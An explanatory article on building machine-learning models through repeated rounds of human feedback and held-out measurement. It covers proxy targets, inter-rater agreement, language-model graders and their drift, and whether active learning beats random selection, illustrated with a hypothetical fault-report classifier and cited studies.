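# Refining a model through repeated rounds of human feedback and machine measurement

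## What the loop is, and what people and machines each contribute

An interactive development loop is a way of building a machine-learning system in repeated rounds. In each round, people examine the system's output and give feedback, developers change the system in response, and a measurement on separate cases shows whether the change helped. Researchers have used such loops to pick out hands in camera images, sort software users' comments and classify news reports of political violence. Developers shape chatbots and robots in much the same way.

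### Three rounds with a text classifier

Suppose a software company receives thousands of user comments a week and wants to find the ones that report a fault. An employee reads 300 comments and marks each as "fault" or "other". Each mark is a *label*, and the 300 labelled comments are the *training data*. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until the function's answers match those labels as closely as possible. The resulting function, which takes a comment and returns a label, is the *model*. A model like this one, which sorts things into classes, is a *classifier*.

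The employee labels another 100 comments and sets them aside as the *held-out test*. Nobody uses them to train the model or to decide what to correct. A model can match its training data very well and still fail on new comments, so the company needs to test it on comments that weren't used to build it.

Suppose 20 of those 100 comments really report a fault. *Precision* is the share of flagged comments that are real fault reports. *Recall* is the share of real fault reports that the model flags. F1, a common summary of the two, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

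| Round | Comments flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A *round* is one pass through output, feedback, update and check. After round 1 the employee reviews the model's output on fresh comments and finds that it flags thank-you notes such as "the crash is gone". She labels forty of these as "other", and the developers retrain the model. Precision rises, but recall drops because the new model leaves most comments containing the word "crash" unflagged, including genuine reports. In round 3 she adds labelled examples of genuine crash reports, and the balance between precision and recall improves.

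The company and its numbers are invented, but real models have shown a similar dip in the middle. *No Second Run* (2026), an account by the groups SII and Xinxu AI of training a language model from scratch, follows three text classifiers through three versions. All three lost accuracy at the second version and improved at the third. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes a process much like the invented company's. Two human coders keep correcting a deployed classifier of software users' comments, and the developers retrain it in batches. The training data grew to 8,757 hand-labelled comments on 40 products.

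An update need not involve retraining. Many teams now have a large language model label data according to a codebook, a written set of definitions and rules, and they revise the codebook between rounds. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, kept the model and its settings fixed and revised only the rules. For one codebook, which sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types, they used 573 reports to find faults in the rules and a separate 1,045 to measure the revisions, and they did not use results from the 1,045 to decide what to revise next. Keeping the two sets separate is harder when corrections come from daily use. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025) describes a tool for monitoring the messaging service Telegram. The tool's users correct the labels shown beside messages, and the stored corrections are used both to evaluate and to refine the classifier.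 A correction used in training can no longer test the resulting classifier, so the team has to set some corrections aside before training.

Some models choose actions instead of sorting inputs into categories. A robot chooses its next movement and a chatbot its next words, and the rule a model uses to choose is its *policy*. The steps in a round are the same as for other models, but the human feedback may be a preference between two answers or a person taking the controls.

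### Where the idea came from

The phrase "interactive machine learning" dates from the early 2000s. Ware and colleagues used it as the title of a 2001 paper in which users build a classifier themselves instead of preparing data for an automatic procedure. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen gave the same title to a 2003 paper, which proposed that users train a classifier, view its output and correct it. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) credits Fails and Olsen with bringing the term into human-computer interaction, and most later work cites Fails and Olsen's version.

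*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* describes Crayons, the tool Fails and Olsen built on this idea for interface designers who knew nothing about image processing. The designer paints a few pixels of a hand with a "skin" crayon and a few of the wall with a "background" crayon. Crayons trains a classifier on those pixels and overlays its classification of every pixel on the picture. In their example, the first classifier mistook much of the hand for background. Painting more skin mostly fixed this, but the second classifier then mistook some of the background for skin, and another round of painting corrected that. Retraining had to take one to three seconds, or designers would lose track of what they were doing. The neural networks of the time were too slow for this, so Fails and Olsen used decision trees, which quickly discard irrelevant features of the image.

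Crayons had no held-out test in its loop. Fails and Olsen wrote that the goal was for the classifier to reflect the designer's intent as shown in the painted examples, and that if it went wrong on a new image, the designer could paint again. That works for someone watching the screen, but it is a poor basis for trusting a classifier on ten thousand comments that nobody will read.

Amershi and colleagues characterise interactive machine learning by rapid, small updates that each focus on one aspect of the model. They contrast it with a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures, met biochemists to hear what was wrong with the grouping, and recomputed it for the next meeting. The biochemists were also giving feedback, but slowly. A round has the same parts whether it takes three seconds or three months, although its speed changes how people behave.

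The fullest general description comes from Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*. They define the process as one in which a user or group builds and refines a mathematical model of a concept through repeated cycles of input and review, a tight loop they call "set-and-check". They divide the system into user, model, data and interface, and the work into six activities:

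- choosing the features the model will use;
- choosing the type of model;
- steering it with feedback;
- assessing its quality;
- deciding whether to stop;
- transferring it to its intended use.

Steering takes most of the time, and Dudley and Kristensson treat the quality check as separate from the steering cycle, something the user can pause to do. A development loop with a held-out test includes that check in every round.

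In their account, the user mainly directs the process in interactive machine learning, whereas in active learning the algorithm selects the cases that people label. Current tools often mix the two. In the image-marking systems that *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) reviews, the system can propose a view while the person chooses where to mark it.

### Who contributes what

*User-oriented machine learning strategies for information extraction* (Pierce and Cardie, 2001) gave an early account of how people and machines can divide the work. People are good at judging whether a piece of extracted information is the kind they want, and machines are good at finding similar pieces quickly in large amounts of text. In a development loop, the machine also scores each version in the same way, applying one rule to every case, while people decide what matters and whether an output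 makes sense.

Experiments that took one side away provide some evidence for this split. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 20 people repeatedly rewrote a language model's labelling instructions with no reference labels to check against. After four or more attempts, only 9 had improved the model's accuracy. The paper's own study, on transcripts of tutoring sessions, shows the opposite gap, since automatic methods that rewrote a codebook without expert labels to guide them did worse than the unrevised first draft. When experts instead labelled disputed cases and explained their reasoning, and a language model turned the explanations into rules, labelling accuracy reached 64.9%, compared with 57.8% for the codebook the experts had revised themselves over six months. This was one project with difficult categories, so the size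 of the gain may not carry over, and even at 64.9% the models disagreed with the experts on about a third of the test.

People and machines are both less steady than this division suggests. Dudley and Kristensson warn that a person's idea of the concept can drift over time and that different people label the same material differently. People also adjust to the model. Amershi and colleagues describe students who used a tool called Wekinator to build gesture-controlled musical instruments. Some changed their goals to suit what the model could do. A professional cellist training Wekinator to recognise her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. The same label may therefore express a different judgement in round 3 than in round 1, and the later judgement may be better.

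F1 against a fixed set of labels is always the same for the same predictions, but a language model acting as judge may give different scores each time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that such judges, given the same prompt repeatedly, agreed poorly with their own earlier scores. Switching off the randomness made the scores repeatable but lowered their agreement with human ratings. Because a judge can be consistently wrong, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which has two small open models score each response three times, reports a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

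### Is the machine's share objective?

Calling the machine's contribution "objective" claims too much for most of these loops. Feinberg's *The Myth of Objective Data* follows the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison in dating the ideal of objectivity to the nineteenth century, alongside photography. Earlier scientific illustrators had tried to draw an ideal specimen. A classifier can seem objective in the way a photograph does, because nobody draws the line between "fault" and "other" by hand, and so the line can seem to come from the data alone.

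The human contribution comes from the labels. A thermostat can respond to temperature without labels, but the fault-report classifier has no such quantity to measure. Instead, it learns from several hundred decisions by one employee and classifies new comments by their statistical resemblance to the ones she labeled. If she labels a confusing menu as a fault, the model will too. Fiebrink and Gillies, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human-Centered Machine Learning*, place the human contribution even earlier, because people's values and goals already shape the decision about what to model.

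One of Tai and Li's codebooks classifies statements about the outcomes of European Council summits, for instance as claiming credit or shifting blame. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suggest that some of the boundaries between categories rested on conventions the first team had worked out among themselves and never fully wrote down. When a model disagrees with such labels, F1 falls in the same way whether the model broke a clear rule, the rule is unclear, or the label is wrong.

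The labels do not have to come from people. In *No Second Run*, a researcher defines each classification task, a strong language model labels the reference set, and AI agents analyse the errors and revise the labelling instructions. The developers state that the resulting score measures agreement with that model, not with human judgement.

Some metrics count something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The same developers judge their web crawlers by coverage, which is the number of pages retrieved divided by an outside estimate of how many pages the site has. No one labels anything, but people still decided that coverage was worth pursuing and which sites to cover, and the denominator is an estimate. It is therefore safer to call such a metric consistent than objective. A consistent metric lets a team compare round 3 with round 1, which is very useful, but people chose what it measures,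 and that choice can be wrong in every round.

### Learning from people and asking for their approval

A person can also review a model's output without teaching the model anything. At the software company, a support worker might check each flagged comment before it reaches the engineers. This spares the engineers some errors, but the model will keep making the same ones unless someone stores the checks and retrains it on them. An employee who labels comments for the next version improves later output but doesn't stop the current version's mistakes from reaching the engineers. Both arrangements are called "human in the loop".

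In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) sort such systems by who controls the decision. Their "human-in-the-loop" example is a video recommender that takes people's corrections into account but still decides what to show. In their "AI-in-the-loop" example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury, and an AI system suggests reconsidering. The physician may change the prescription or answer that relieving acute pain matters more. Accuracy, precision and recall are suitable measures for the recommender, but a test of the medical system has to include how the physician interprets its advice and what happens to patients.

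Whether a person controls a system's decisions is a separate question from whether the system learns from that person. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection, where AI flags transactions and people confirm them, as a case where the AI is in control, and the confirmations may or may not be added to a training set. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accept interactive machine learning as a true loop because feedback returns to the model and alters it, but they add that learning loops are "not designed to provide oversight". They advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether the person is there for training or for decisions and, if for decisions, what evidence shows that the person has any effect. They also see a motive for vagueness about the person's role, since some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on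 automated processing.

Developers already train language models on human comparisons and release them to a wide public, so Wilson and colleagues go too far when they say that learning loops are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings. The distinction between improving a model and preventing harm still holds. One action can do both, as when a person takes over from a robot and the developers keep the correction as training data. But developers need a better held-out score to show that the model learned, and separate evidence of prevented harm to show that the takeover worked.

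### The steps of a round

Before the first round, people decide what the model should predict and how they will measure success, and they may revisit both later. Each round then runs in this order:

1. **Output.** The current model labels, answers or acts on new cases.
2. **Selection.** People, or a selection rule, pick the cases for review.
3. **Feedback.** People correct labels or reasons, compare outputs, or take over from an acting system.
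4. **Update.** Developers turn the feedback into a change to the model or its written instructions.
5. **Check.** Developers run the old and new versions on the same held-out test.
6. **Decision.** They keep the update or reject it, and either start another round or stop.

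## Deciding what the model should predict and how success is measured

Before the first round, people choose a *proxy target*, the measurable quantity that the model will learn to predict in place of the thing they care about. The software company cares about defects in its product, but comments don't come with a record of whether a defect prompted them. The company uses the employee's "fault" label in place of that record. It could instead use a one-star rating or an engineer's decision to open a repair ticket. Each choice would produce a different model, and later rounds would only make the model better at predicting the target the company chose.

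### Why test scores cannot settle the choice

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) describes the problem with two functions. The function *g* turns recorded outcomes into the proxy, and the model, *f*, predicts the proxy from other information about each case. Developers can test *f* because they know the proxy's value for every held-out case, but they can't test *g*, because that would mean comparing the proxy with something nobody recorded. People have to use their knowledge of the subject to judge the proxy's *relevance*, or how faithfully it represents the goal. If the employee's labels don't match the real defects well, a model can reach an F1 of 0.80 on those labels and still miss most of the defects.

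Guo and colleagues recount a well-known failure in American healthcare. Obermeyer and colleagues found bias in an algorithm meant to identify patients with complex health needs. Its developers had trained it to predict future cost, which depends on income as well as illness.

Developers usually pick proxies from the data they already have. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. The data scientists weighed five things when choosing a target: validity (whether the target measures the intended concept), predictive performance, simplicity, the resources needed, and how easily the target would transfer to another institution. They were more willing to compromise on validity than on performance. One went ahead with a project only if the model had at least a 0.7 chance of ranking a random positive case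 above a random negative one. None had a comparable cut-off for validity, probably because, as Guerdan and colleagues suggest, it doesn't reduce to one number.

That imbalance can change the target. One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, which proved hard to predict. The interviewee then switched to kidney function, which was closely related to biomarkers already in the data. But those biomarkers overlapped so much with the definition of the new outcome that a good score might have reflected little else. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for clinical use.

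Teams can sometimes partly check relevance. Another interviewee had trustworthy reading-test scores from only a small fraction of schools, so the team estimated reading ability from pupils' work in an early software lesson and compared the estimates with those scores. The software company could ask an engineer to try to reproduce the problem in fifty comments, which it should draw at random. A third interviewee abandoned a model for coeliac disease because it was meant for everyone who came to the clinic, but only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results. Repair tickets have the same flaw if engineers open them only for comments that somebody chose to forward.

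### What people choose when only one objective has a number

Guo and colleagues tested whether quick feedback on performance makes people less likely to choose relevant targets. They recruited 48 students in science and technology subjects who had completed at least a machine-learning course or tutorial. Each student played a data scientist in a university's student affairs office and worked on two tasks with survey data about the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find students whose mental health had suffered, so the office could offer them therapy, and the other was to find students whose grades had suffered, so it could offer them tutoring.

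For each task the participants had ten yes-or-no survey outcomes, such as "frequently feel worried about mental health" or "frequently washing hands". They could use one outcome alone or join two with "or", which gives 10 single targets and 45 pairs, 55 in all. Whenever a participant tried a target, the system trained a simple model and displayed its recall, which the paper calls sensitivity. Participants had up to fifteen minutes per task to pick the target they thought most useful in practice, considering both relevance and recall. Each of them used two of four interfaces, so 24 people used each one:

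- free trial and error, with recall shown for each target tried but no recommendations;
- a list of targets ranked by relevance;
- a list ranked by recall;
- a list that put the *Pareto front* first, meaning the targets that no other target beat on one objective without losing on the other.

The relevance score came from a text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compared the numbers for each target's description with those for the goal. Of the four interfaces, only the relevance-ranked list and the Pareto list displayed this score.

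Participants without the score chose targets that were easier to predict and less relevant. The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.8 is large.

| Interfaces compared | Recall of the chosen target | Relevance of the chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, against Pareto list | 0.84 higher | 1.16 lower |
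| Recall ranking, against Pareto list | 1.13 higher | 1.34 lower |
| Recall ranking, against relevance ranking | 0.84 higher | 1.33 lower |
| Trial and error, against relevance ranking | no effect size given | 1.14 lower |

The order in which participants tried the candidate targets suggests how this happened. In free trial and error, they started with highly relevant targets and drifted towards ones with higher recall. People with the relevance ranking also pursued higher recall, but mostly stopped before relevance fell very far. Guo and colleagues think the fast feedback contributed, since people who had to wait longer for each result might have stayed with the relevant targets they tried first.

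The participants seem not to have noticed the drift. They rated their final choice "moderately relevant" on average and reported giving the two objectives similar weight, whichever interface they used. One participant saw that some targets had higher recall, reconsidered, and found a reason those targets could be relevant after all.

Showing both objectives may also have saved effort. People examined an average of 8.5 different targets with the Pareto list, compared with 14.8 in trial and error and 20 with the relevance ranking. They took 286 seconds with the Pareto list and 402 in trial and error, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). Of the 24 people who used the Pareto list, 18 preferred it to their other interface. Examining fewer targets can be a drawback, though, because someone who looks at eight out of 55 has fewer chances to notice that the relevance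 score is wrong.

The main result is partly circular, because Guo and colleagues measured relevance with the same embedding model whose scores two of the interfaces displayed. People who saw those scores could be expected to do well on them. When the researchers recalculated relevance from the participants' own judgements, the pattern held but weakened. The recall ranking still did worse than the Pareto list (0.84) and the relevance ranking (0.78), but the gap between trial and error and the Pareto list shrank to 0.75 and was no longer significant (p = 0.066). The evidence against ranking targets by performance is therefore stronger than the evidence against letting people explore freely.

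The researchers also picked outcomes for which higher relevance came with lower recall, and for the second task they reused the first task's data under new variable names. The experiment therefore can't show how often real projects face this trade-off. Subject experts might resist a high score better than the students did, but the interviewee who switched from heart disease to kidney function was a working data scientist.

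### Cohen's kappa

To justify the relevance score, Guo and colleagues had to show that it agreed with people. Simple percentage agreement is a poor measure of this, because two raters who both answer "other" most of the time will agree often by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that. Suppose two employees at the software company label the same 100 comments independently:

| | Second employee: fault | Second employee: other | Total |
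|---|---|---|---|
| First employee: fault | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First employee: other | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 70 = 82 comments, so observed agreement is 0.82. If each had handed out the same number of labels at random, both would have said "fault" on 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044 of the comments and "other" on 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624, for an expected agreement of 0.668. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

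(0.82 − 0.668) ÷ (1 − 0.668) = 0.46

Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here, the agreement rate was 82%, but agreement beyond chance was less than half of what was possible.

In the relevance check, four students who couldn't see the model's scores judged which target was more relevant in each of 30 pairs per topic. On mental health, the average kappa was 0.442 between a student and the embedding model, and 0.454 between students. On academic performance, it was 0.643 with the model and 0.491 between students. The students therefore agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a reasonable standard for a rough guide. But they often disagreed with each other, and an embedding model mainly detects similar wording and subject matter, so it could miss a causal link that an expert would see.

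Kappa is also risky to optimise for. One of the data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed built an essay grader with a six-point scale and tuned it on weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores. The penalty is small when the model gives a 5 and the human grader gave a 6, and the resulting model almost never awarded a 6. Some students resubmitted their essays thirty or more times trying to get a perfect score. The team switched to a measure that balanced accuracy with some chance of a top mark.

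### How criteria change while people grade

In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014), Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues gave the name "concept evolution" to the drift in a labeller's idea of a category, which Dudley and Kristensson later warned about. Kulesza and colleagues showed that people labelled more consistently with a tool that helped them organise and revise their decisions as they went.

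The same problem returned with language models. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen. This tool suggests criteria for judging a language model's output, writes an automatic test for each criterion, and keeps the tests that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Most of the practitioners were checking names that a model had extracted from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to do some grading to work out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift".

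Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by rejecting any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead marked an acceptable answer as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, so that grade recorded a judgement the participant no longer held.

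The two practitioners may have moved from "all" to "most" because they had clarified what they wanted, or because they were settling for what the model could do, as the Wekinator students did when they changed their goals. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) argues that a person's target may even form during the interaction, so that someone who asks an assistant for a chart might have ended up wanting a different one if the first drafts had been different. There is no method for measuring this yet, but the theory is a good reason to write down the original goal before looking at any output.

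People's ratings also vary even when their criteria stay much the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Both waves secretly included the same human-written idea. The two ratings of that idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.586, where 1 would mean identical ratings each time. One person's rating would have had to move by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before anyone could be confident that their view had really changed. The weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed roughly the same.

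Between the waves, the team tuned an automated evaluator to the first ratings and had it choose the second set of ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the unchanged idea's score also rose, by 0.44. After the team subtracted each person's change on the unchanged idea, the gain became −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement was transient, but the interval includes a modest real gain, and the 0.44 rise was not significantly different from zero. The study is stronger evidence that single ratings are noisy than that the researchers' standards rose. Repeating an item takes little effort, and without it the team would have had no reason to doubt the 0.29-point gain.

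### Keeping an automated grader in line with people

Few teams can regrade thousands of outputs by hand whenever a criterion changes. Many have a language model grade outputs using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with a description of each score, and compare a sample of its grades with human grades. The model's grades are one more proxy for the judgement of the people who wrote the rubric.

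A rubric's wording affects how closely the grader agrees with people. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that removing the criteria from the grader's instructions reduced its correlation with human scores more than removing the reference answer did. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric edits on student essays and on answers to instructions. Representative examples and added context tended to raise agreement with people, while more complex criteria tended to lower it. The same edit could affect two graders differently. On the organisation of one set of essays, a fuller rubric raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.497 to 0.544 but lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.547 to 0.529. Both models are now old, so the particular numbers matter less than the general advice to test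 an edit on the grader in use.

Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on whether a person and a grader put pairs of cases in the same order. They chose it because automated graders often use a narrower or shifted part of the scale. A grader that always gives one point less than a person would have a low kappa but a perfect tau. They also found that graders agree with people more where people agree with each other, so a team should measure human agreement first. If agreement between two employees is only 0.46, the rubric may be the cause of a grader's low score.

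Rewriting a criterion doesn't guarantee that the grades will change to match. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 medical conversations and their answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases in the Gemma set and 32.2% in the Llama set. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain failure rates this high.

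One way to revise a rubric is to have several automated graders score the same outputs, then rewrite the clauses they disagree on. This can lead the graders to a shared reading of the rubric that is no closer to the reading of human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the method with five graders on three datasets. On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, while their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

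Human grades are therefore needed at some point, and it matters how they are used. The simplest correction compares the grader's scores with trusted ones and shifts or stretches them to fit. In *Who Drifted* (2026), where the trusted scores came from a stronger model instead of people, this cut the error of a cheap grader that was too generous about helpfulness by 19% on new cases. It couldn't help with verbosity, because the grader's verbosity scores carried almost no information to rescale. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also reports that rescaling was not enough, and that the gain in agreement with people depended on showing the grader human-rated examples as it worked. Cases used to fit the correction or as examples for the grader can't also be used to measure the grader.

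A grader that agrees with people today may not do so next month. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift" when the incoming cases have changed but the grader has not. Upgrading the grader is even riskier. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem.

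Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls on a fixed set of cases before a new grader scores anything that matters. If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, the team can recalibrate. If the cases now rank in a different order, the team should score the old cases again with the new grader. If most cases now get the same score, the team should not use the grader for that task.

### A working procedure

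For the software company, the work before and between rounds could go as follows.

1. Write the goal in one sentence that doesn't mention the available data, such as "find comments that describe a defect an engineer could fix", and add the decision that will depend on the answer.
2. List several proxies, including combinations. Beside each, note which cases its records leave out.
3. Ask at least two people who know the product to rate each proxy's relevance separately, before anyone trains a model. Calculate their agreement and discuss the cases where they differ.
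4. Train a quick model for each proxy and put its score next to the relevance rating. Drop any proxy that another one beats on both, choose among the rest, and write down why. The ratings need to stay in view during the choice. The students in the experiment by Guo and colleagues had judged relevance just before choosing a target, and those who then saw only recall drifted anyway.
5. Check the chosen proxy on a small random sample against the closest available evidence of the real goal, such as an engineer's attempt to reproduce the defect.
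6. Whenever a criterion changes, record the date, the old and new wording, and the case that prompted it. Regrade the earlier cases that the change could affect, then rescore the old and new models on the revised grades. Otherwise a gain between rounds may come from the new criterion and not from the model.
7. Mix a few already graded cases into each batch, unmarked, to see how much the graders vary. Compare any automated grader with fresh human grades after a change to the rubric, the grader or the kind of comments coming in.

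## Choosing which cases people review

Suppose the software company's employee has time to label only 100 comments in each round. The choice of comments affects how much the model learns and whether the company finds out about the model's mistakes.

The simplest choice is a random sample. About 20 of the 100 comments would be fault reports, as in the held-out test. Because the sample resembles the week's comments, the company can use it to estimate how often the model is wrong. But the model already labels most of those comments correctly, so many of her answers would do little to improve it. Random sampling is especially inefficient for rare classes. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, report that less than 1% of Google's ads are clickbait, so 500 random ads would contain fewer than five examples on average.

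In *active learning*, the model selects the cases people review, usually the ones where its predictions are least certain. Developers use the same idea to decide which pairs of chatbot answers people should compare, or when a robot should ask for help.

The employee can also pick cases herself, as she did with the thank-you notes after round 1. A person can spot the pattern behind several errors and search for more examples. But she can only search for errors she has noticed, and she can pick too many examples of one pattern, which lowered recall in round 2.

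Finally, she can write new comments meant to make the model fail, which researchers call *adversarial data collection*. These comments can cover problems that no customer has reported yet, but they may not read like what customers write.

### How active learning works

Active learning usually starts with a *pool*, a large collection of unlabelled cases. In the version that Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested, the procedure is roughly this:

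1. Set aside a random held-out test. Label a small random sample of the remaining cases and train a first model on it.
2. Run the model on every case still in the pool.
3. Score each case with a *selection rule*.
4. Have people label the cases with the highest scores.
5. Add the new labels to the training data and retrain the model.
6. Measure the model on the held-out test. Go back to step 2 until the labelling budget runs out or the test score stops improving.

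The most common selection rule is *uncertainty sampling*, and a common measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If the model gives a comment probability *p* of being a fault report, the entropy in bits is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives both labels a probability of 0.5. With more than two classes, the formula adds up −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them.

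| Comment | Probability of "fault" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "It crashed when I saved" | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| "Saving takes forever" | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| "I can't find the export button" | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The employee would see the third comment first. A comment with a probability of 0.05 would go to the back of the queue with the first comment, since the model's confidence is equally high for both.

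*Query by committee* trains several models and selects the cases on which they disagree. Lowell and colleagues used committees of ten, with each model trained on a different random resample of the labelled data. Suppose all ten give one comment a probability of 0.50, while five give another 0.95 and five give it 0.05. The average is 0.50 in both cases, so both averages have an entropy of 1 bit. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models gives a measure of disagreement, which is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 for the first comment and 1.00 − 0.29 = 0.71 for the second. The first comment may just be ambiguous. The second is probably the better one to ask about, because the existing labels support two different answers and a new label could decide between them.

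Both rules can fill a batch with near-copies. If 100 customers complain about the same new menu, all 100 comments may have high entropy, even though labelling a handful would be enough. Selecting for *diversity* means choosing cases that differ from one another. Core-set selection, for example, represents each case as a list of numbers and picks cases so that every unlabelled case has a labelled one nearby.

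Krause and Chang choose cases by both uncertainty and diversity. A language model labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign, and software then groups the ads within each label by similarity. Where a clickbait group overlaps a benign one, experts review the most similar pairs of ads with different labels. If there are too many pairs, the experts start with those that cover more of the range of ads.

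### Does it beat random selection?

Active learning, in which a rule selects the cases people label, sometimes works better than choosing cases at random, but usually not by much. Lowell and colleagues simulated it by hiding the labels in existing datasets and revealing each one when the rule selected that case. They tried three kinds of text classifier on four datasets, and active learning beat random selection in 60.9% of the comparisons. For 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, at least one of the rules beat random selection, but a real team has to choose its rule before it knows which one that will be. With a fifth of the pool labelled, one neural network told opinions from factual statements with 88.4% accuracy using uncertainty sampling and 87.9% using random cases. Results were more consistently positive for finding the names of people, places and organisations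 in text.

In the same experiments, when one model selected the data and a different model trained on it, the selected data beat randomly chosen data in only 37.5% of comparisons. Teams often keep labelled data after replacing the model they first collected it for, so if the company replaces its classifier next year, it may end up training the new one on data that suited the old one.

Larger comparisons haven't settled which selection rule is best or whether any of them reliably beats random selection. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier benchmarks that contradict each other on both points. In one of them, random selection beat most active strategies in 89% of the experiments. More elaborate rules don't always do better, either. In *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016), plain entropy did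 well over 44 datasets, while one of the more sophisticated rules beat random selection on only 20.

Whether uncertainty sampling beats random selection can depend on the measure. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, ran a simple classifier 100 times on each of three small datasets. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection on all three by 1.09 to 1.77 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) over budgets of 20 to 120 labels. On breast-cancer data, its lead peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.27 with 400. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, its balanced accuracy with 120 labels was 1.12 points higher. But at the setting where 5% of background events would raise a false alarm, the share of real signals the model found was 8.31 points lower than with random selection, so random selection would have been better for an astronomer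 who needed few false alarms.

Most of these experiments used small models with little pretraining. Extensive pretraining could leave less for selection to add, or it could make a model's uncertainty a better guide to what it still needs to learn. Recent results are mixed. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) reports that random selection needed 33% to 100% more training data than the best selection methods to reach the same performance. Simple uncertainty sampling did best, and two methods that aim for diversity did little better than random. The training examples were machine-generated, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people make labelling mistakes. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain from selecting which pairs of answers to compare.

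Google's result is the most striking, but it is hard to interpret. Krause and Chang fine-tuned two small language models to recognise unsafe ads, using either about 100,000 crowdsourced labels or a few hundred expert labels of selected ads. With the expert labels, the larger model's agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. The smaller model hardly changed. The crowd's labels were themselves in limited agreement with the experts', with kappas of 0.59 and 0.41, and Krause and Chang report no model trained on expert labels of *random* ads. Better labels, rather than the choice of ads, could therefore explain much of the gain. The test ads also came from the selected set, so the scores measure performance on confusing ads, not ordinary traffic.

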